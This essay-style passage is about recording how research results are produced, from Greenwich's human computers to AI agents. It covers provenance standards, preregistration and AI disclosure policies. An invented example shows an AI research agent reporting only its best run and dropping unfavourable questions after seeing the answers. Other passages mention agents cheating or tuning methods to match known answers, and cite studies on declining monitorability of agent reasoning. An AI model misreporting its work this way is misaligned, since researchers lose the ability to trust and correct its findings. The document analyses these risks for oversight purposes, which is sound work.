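George Airy, who directed Greenwich from 1835 to 1881, divided every operation there into separate tasks, according to Cambridge University Library's *Papers of George Biddell Airy*. His computers worked on printed forms that set out the steps in order, with a space for each number, so that someone fairly inexperienced could get through a long calculation. The completed forms also recorded how each result was reached. If a computer subtracted a correction instead of adding it, the wrong number stayed on the sheet next to the ones it came from, and someone could find the mistake years later.

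Cambridge University Library's *Greenwich Reduction Registers, 1835* describes volumes of these forms that run to 1930. They probably began with Airy's effort to clear a backlog of observations dating back to 1750, and some include the names of assistants such as John Glaisher and Hugh Breen. The observatory also recorded who was fit to use which instrument. Cambridge University Library's *Papers on computers' orders, 1881* shows that two senior colleagues certified the computer W. A. Peat in 1881, and that Airy approved him to observe with the altazimuth, which measures a star's height and direction. Someone who noticed odd altazimuth readings could look up who had permission to take them.

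But a form has spaces only for the steps its designer expected. A computer who worked out a correction in two ways could record the rejected version only in the margin. The designer had already chosen the formula, which every sheet repeated without explanation. The computers' names also reveal little about them. The University of Warwick's *Human Computers at the Greenwich Observatory and the Nautical Almanac Office 1765-1925* outlines a project in which the historian Mary Croarken had to search several archives to learn about their education, methods and later careers.

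### Names in the acknowledgements

By the 1970s, biologists who studied how genes spread through populations were handing their calculations to computer programmers. The biologists Emilia Huerta-Sánchez and Rori Rohlfs suspected that many of these programmers were women whose names appeared only in the acknowledgements. They and their students searched for such women and published the results in *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics* (Dung, López and colleagues, 2019).

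The students went through 883 articles that the journal *Theoretical Population Biology* published between 1970 and 1990. They listed each article's authors and the people it thanked for programming, and sorted both groups by gender. Women made up 43.2% of the programmers but 7.4% of the authors, as Lab Manager's *Study Reveals the Hidden Contributions of Women to Science* reports. In the 1970s, women made up 59% of the programmers. That share fell as programming became a more prestigious job and employers began to see it as men's work.

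These percentages don't show that a woman was less likely to become an author than a man who had done the same programming. Even if biologists had left all programmers off the author list, women would have been left off more often because they did so much of the programming. The team's interviews are better evidence of unequal treatment. In Brown University's *New study reveals the ‘Hidden Figures’ of computational biology* (2019), Huerta-Sánchez says researchers from the period described not considering female programmers for authorship as common practice. The researchers were recalling events from forty years earlier, though they had worked in the field themselves.

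An acknowledgement also doesn't show what the programmer decided. Someone who writes a simulation may choose how many times to run it and when to stop, and either choice can affect the result. A reader who sees only thanks "for programming" can't tell who made those choices. The students also couldn't count programmers whom nobody had thanked, who are as hard to find as the unnamed statisticians in drug company trials.

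### Seventy-two coefficients

Program code preserves far more decisions than a form or an acknowledgement, if researchers keep and share it. In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by asking Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's 2014 paper, giving the agents different amounts of information. An exact match required the correct odds ratio (how much the odds of supporting a policy change with immigration), z-score (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) and number of stars for statistical significance.

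With the original code, both agents reproduced all 72. The only discrepancy was a misprint in the paper, which gave two stars to a result whose z-score of 2.458 warranted only one. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% on average, even though it had the published tables in some runs. Codex matched 1.1% from the methods alone and 39.4% when it also had the tables.

Every run differed considerably from that 39.4%. Codex matched at least 95.8% of the numbers in two runs and almost none in others. Alizadeh and colleagues think that in the successful runs Codex may have worked out which routine and rounding the original software used. But an agent that can see the published numbers can keep adjusting its method until it matches them, which is another reason to withhold the answer from a checker.

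Brady and Finnigan's paper and supplement had left out four decisions:

- what to do with the code 999,996, which the 1996 survey used for people who gave no household income;
- how to record self-employment for people outside the labour force;
- how to sort each survey's education codes into three levels;
- which country to leave out as the baseline for comparing the others.

How an agent settled these questions changed the number of people in an analysis by up to about 1,000. Mishandling the income code could distort the results most. Suppose 990 people earn 30,000 on average and ten gave no answer. If an agent treats the code for no answer as an income, the average rises to about 39,700. That is an error, whereas an agent can reasonably choose to drop the ten people or estimate their incomes. The baseline country probably mattered least, because changing it normally alters only the figures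 for individual countries.

Alizadeh and colleagues mostly blame the documentation, not the agents. That is reasonable, since the same agents succeeded once they had the code. The agents had even received some help that the paper doesn't give, including instructions for building several of the variables. (These instructions covered education, so it is odd that the education codes still caused trouble.)

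Having the missing code would rarely have reversed a finding. Once the agents had details of the statistical model, they got the direction and significance right more than 91% of the time. But a checker who got a different number would not have known whether the original researchers had made a mistake, the checker had made one, or the two had made different choices.

### Entities, activities and agents

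Even complete code doesn't show who ran it, on whose instructions, or whether the published table came from that version. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general format for recording this information. The *PROV Model Primer* (W3C, 2013) explains the format's three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity produces or changes entities, usually using other entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, so a lead researcher and an AI agent would both qualify.

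In the primer's example, a blogger called Betty thinks she has found an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She learns from the provenance record that Derek, acting on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart from the combined figures. Betty can check the dataset, the list and the combined figures separately to find where any error entered.

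In a PROV record of the eclipse analysis, the star measurements and the value of e would be entities, and the calculation would be an activity that used both. Davidson and Furner would be the agents who made the measurements, acting on behalf of Dyson. The results of 0.93 and 1.52 arcseconds would also be entities, and a reader could trace both to the same measurements but different values of e. PROV also lets people record that an activity followed a plan, which could include a decision rule.

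PROV doesn't require anyone to record every step. An assistant who ran twenty tests could describe one of them perfectly in PROV and leave out the other nineteen.

NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), an American national standard, provides a simpler list for recording people's contributions. It defines fourteen roles. "Formal analysis" covers applying statistical or computational techniques, "data curation" includes cleaning the data, and "validation" means verifying that the results can be reproduced. With such a list, the population biologists could have credited their programmers under "software". Study 329 would have had to list someone under "writing – original draft", and an honest entry would have named the hired writer.

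Under CRediT, someone who ran one test and someone who ran twenty still get the same label, "formal analysis". CRediT may also hide an AI agent's work, because if an article lists only its human authors, the person who typed the request will probably get the credit for the analysis.

### A sample record

A record of an alignment experiment needs more detail than either system requires. Suppose a lead researcher asks an AI agent whether a new training method makes a chatbot less sycophantic. The agent writes in its draft that the method cut sycophantic answers from 30% to 22%. This experiment and all the entries below are invented.

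| Field | Entry | Steering it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Chatbot: Model A, version 3. Research agent: Model B, version 7 | Error, such as testing the wrong version |
| Prompt | "Test whether the method reduces sycophancy. We expect a clear drop." | Expectation effect |
| Data | 1,000 test questions, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Error, such as using an old or altered file |
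| Attempts | Eight training runs: 22%, 27%, 29%, 31%, 28%, 30%, 26% and one crash | Selection |
| Exclusions | 40 "ambiguous" questions, dropped after the first run | Discretion and selection |
| Decision rule | Written the day before training: an average fall of at least 5 points over all completed runs | Discretion and selection |
| Code | The exact scripts for each run | Error and discretion |
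| Checker | A second researcher, who had the data and code but not the draft | Error, and expectation effects in the checking |

The 22% figure is accurate, but it comes from the best of the eight runs. The seven that finished averaged 27.6%, a fall of 2.4 points. The rule required a fall of 5 points, so the method failed the test. The lead researcher could not have known this from the draft.

The exclusions also made the method look better. In the first run, the agent counted 211 sycophantic answers to 960 questions, or 22%. The 40 questions it dropped had produced 31 more, and including them raises the rate to 24.2%. The original chatbot's rate is 30% with or without them, because it gave sycophantic answers to only 12 of the 40. The dropped questions may be ambiguous, but the agent dropped them after seeing the answers, so the lead researcher should read all 40 before accepting that explanation.

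The prompt shows that the agent knew which result the team wanted, but not whether this knowledge changed anything. To test that, the lead researcher can remove the prompt's second sentence and run the agent again several times. This requires the exact wording and the same version of the agent, so it becomes impossible if the developer withdraws that version.

If the record listed another copy of Model B as the checker, the check would be less reassuring, because that copy might make the same mistakes as the agent. A human checker could also miss a choice that looks normal, such as a scoring script that counts every refusal as honest. With the scripts on file, someone with a different view of honesty could rescore the answers.

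The software that runs the jobs should record the versions, times and attempts automatically, because an agent that ignored six completed runs in its draft might also leave them out of a record it wrote itself. Automatic records would still not include runs made on other computers.

### Writing the plan first

The decision rule is useful only if its date is accurate, because anyone can write a rule that fits results they have already seen. Preregistration makes standard what the observers at Sobral did when they noted early on that the plates were blurred. Before they see the data, researchers put their hypothesis and planned analysis in a registry that records the date. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds, so the researchers have less reason to hunt for a significant result.

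Studies that commit to a plan in advance report fewer successes. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials, only two did. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found a similar contrast in psychology, where 96% of ordinary articles but only 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis.

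Neither comparison was an experiment. The later heart trials may have had to beat better existing treatments, and psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Still, differences this large are hard to explain unless a good deal of selection was going on before.

But researchers often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared preregistered articles in *Psychological Science* with their plans. They found deviations in every study, and the researchers had fully disclosed them in only one. A departure can be sensible, for instance when a telescope loses focus. It becomes a problem when readers aren't told about it and assume the researchers followed the plan.

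AI agents can write more detailed plans than people do. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which none of the human plans mentioned. The researchers also compared the number of analyses each plan implied with the number the analyst delivered. Claude Code delivered 2.6 times as many as planned, the human teams 1.8 times as many, and Codex about the same number. (The paper calls Claude Code's excess "an order of magnitude", which would mean tenfold.)

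The researchers' way of counting planned analyses probably exaggerates how far Claude Code strayed from its plan. They multiplied a plan's number of outcomes by its number of immigration measures, which gives at most 21. That count ignores thirteen further analyses that the plan had announced, each leaving out a different country. The number of analyses is also a poor test of whether an agent kept to its plan. For example, it would not have revealed that decision rules were missing from Claude Code's conclusions.

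Agents also make it easier to cheat on preregistration. Trying an analysis before registering it may take a person weeks, but an agent that already has the data may need only minutes. The lead researcher can prevent this by releasing the data only after the plan is on file. An agent could also register twenty different plans and cite only the one that worked. Preventing that requires a registry that shows all of a project's plans together.

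### Twenty minutes on camera

Records help readers only if authors publish them, and authors seem reluctant to mention AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu reported in 2025 that of about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023, 76 included an explicit disclosure of AI use. Many of the other authors presumably had nothing to disclose, but even if AI was used for only a tenth of the papers, about 1% of that tenth disclosed it.

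Some conferences now allow authors to use AI if they disclose how they used it. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use such text if they disclose that they did and take full responsibility for the work. An AI system still can't be an author, and ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, also restricts authorship to people.

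The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the same field, has gone further for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee worries that authors can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must disclose substantive use of AI, though not help with grammar. The committee also suggests that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if it only states that the authors used no AI. This is a good idea, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an author who doesn't mention AI used none or didn't disclose it.

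Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest parts. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

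STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable if only one member watches each video, but less so if several do.

The video suits mathematics better than experiments. A correct proof stands regardless of how many failed attempts came before it, so an author who can explain the proof has explained the result. How to interpret an experimental result also depends on what else was tried. In the invented sycophancy study, the lead researcher could talk fluently about the training method without having heard of the other seven runs. A more useful video would have the researcher go through the attempts, exclusions and decision rule and explain why each choice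 was reasonable, which would be hard for someone who had read only the agent's draft.

### Logs too long to read

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, made 1,601 attempts. If each attempt's log took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take one person about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Reading a sample takes less time but can miss rare problems. At the 2.4% rate of cheating in that study, a person who read fifty randomly chosen logs would have about a 30% chance of finding no cheating.

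This is a good reason to keep a short record with fixed fields as well as the full log. Ordinary software can count the completed runs, compare the date of an exclusion with the date of the first result, and flag any draft that doesn't mention the decision rule. A person can then read the parts of the log that look wrong. The software finds only problems someone anticipated, so it is still worth reading a few logs at random.

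A second AI could also summarise the log, but that summary is itself a delegated derivation. If each statement in it links to the relevant lines of the log, the lead researcher can check whether the statement is true. Omissions are harder to find. It would be safer to take the number of attempts from the job software than from the summary.

The reasoning that models write in their logs may also become less useful as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Its tests, run at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

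The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

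These results are encouraging, but reasoning can predict an action without giving the real motive for it. If the agent in the sycophancy study writes "I will remove the 40 ambiguous questions" and then removes them, its reasoning predicts the action, but the lead researcher still doesn't know whether the agent chose those questions because they were ambiguous or because they made the method look worse. The timestamps at least show that the agent had seen the answers before it removed the questions.
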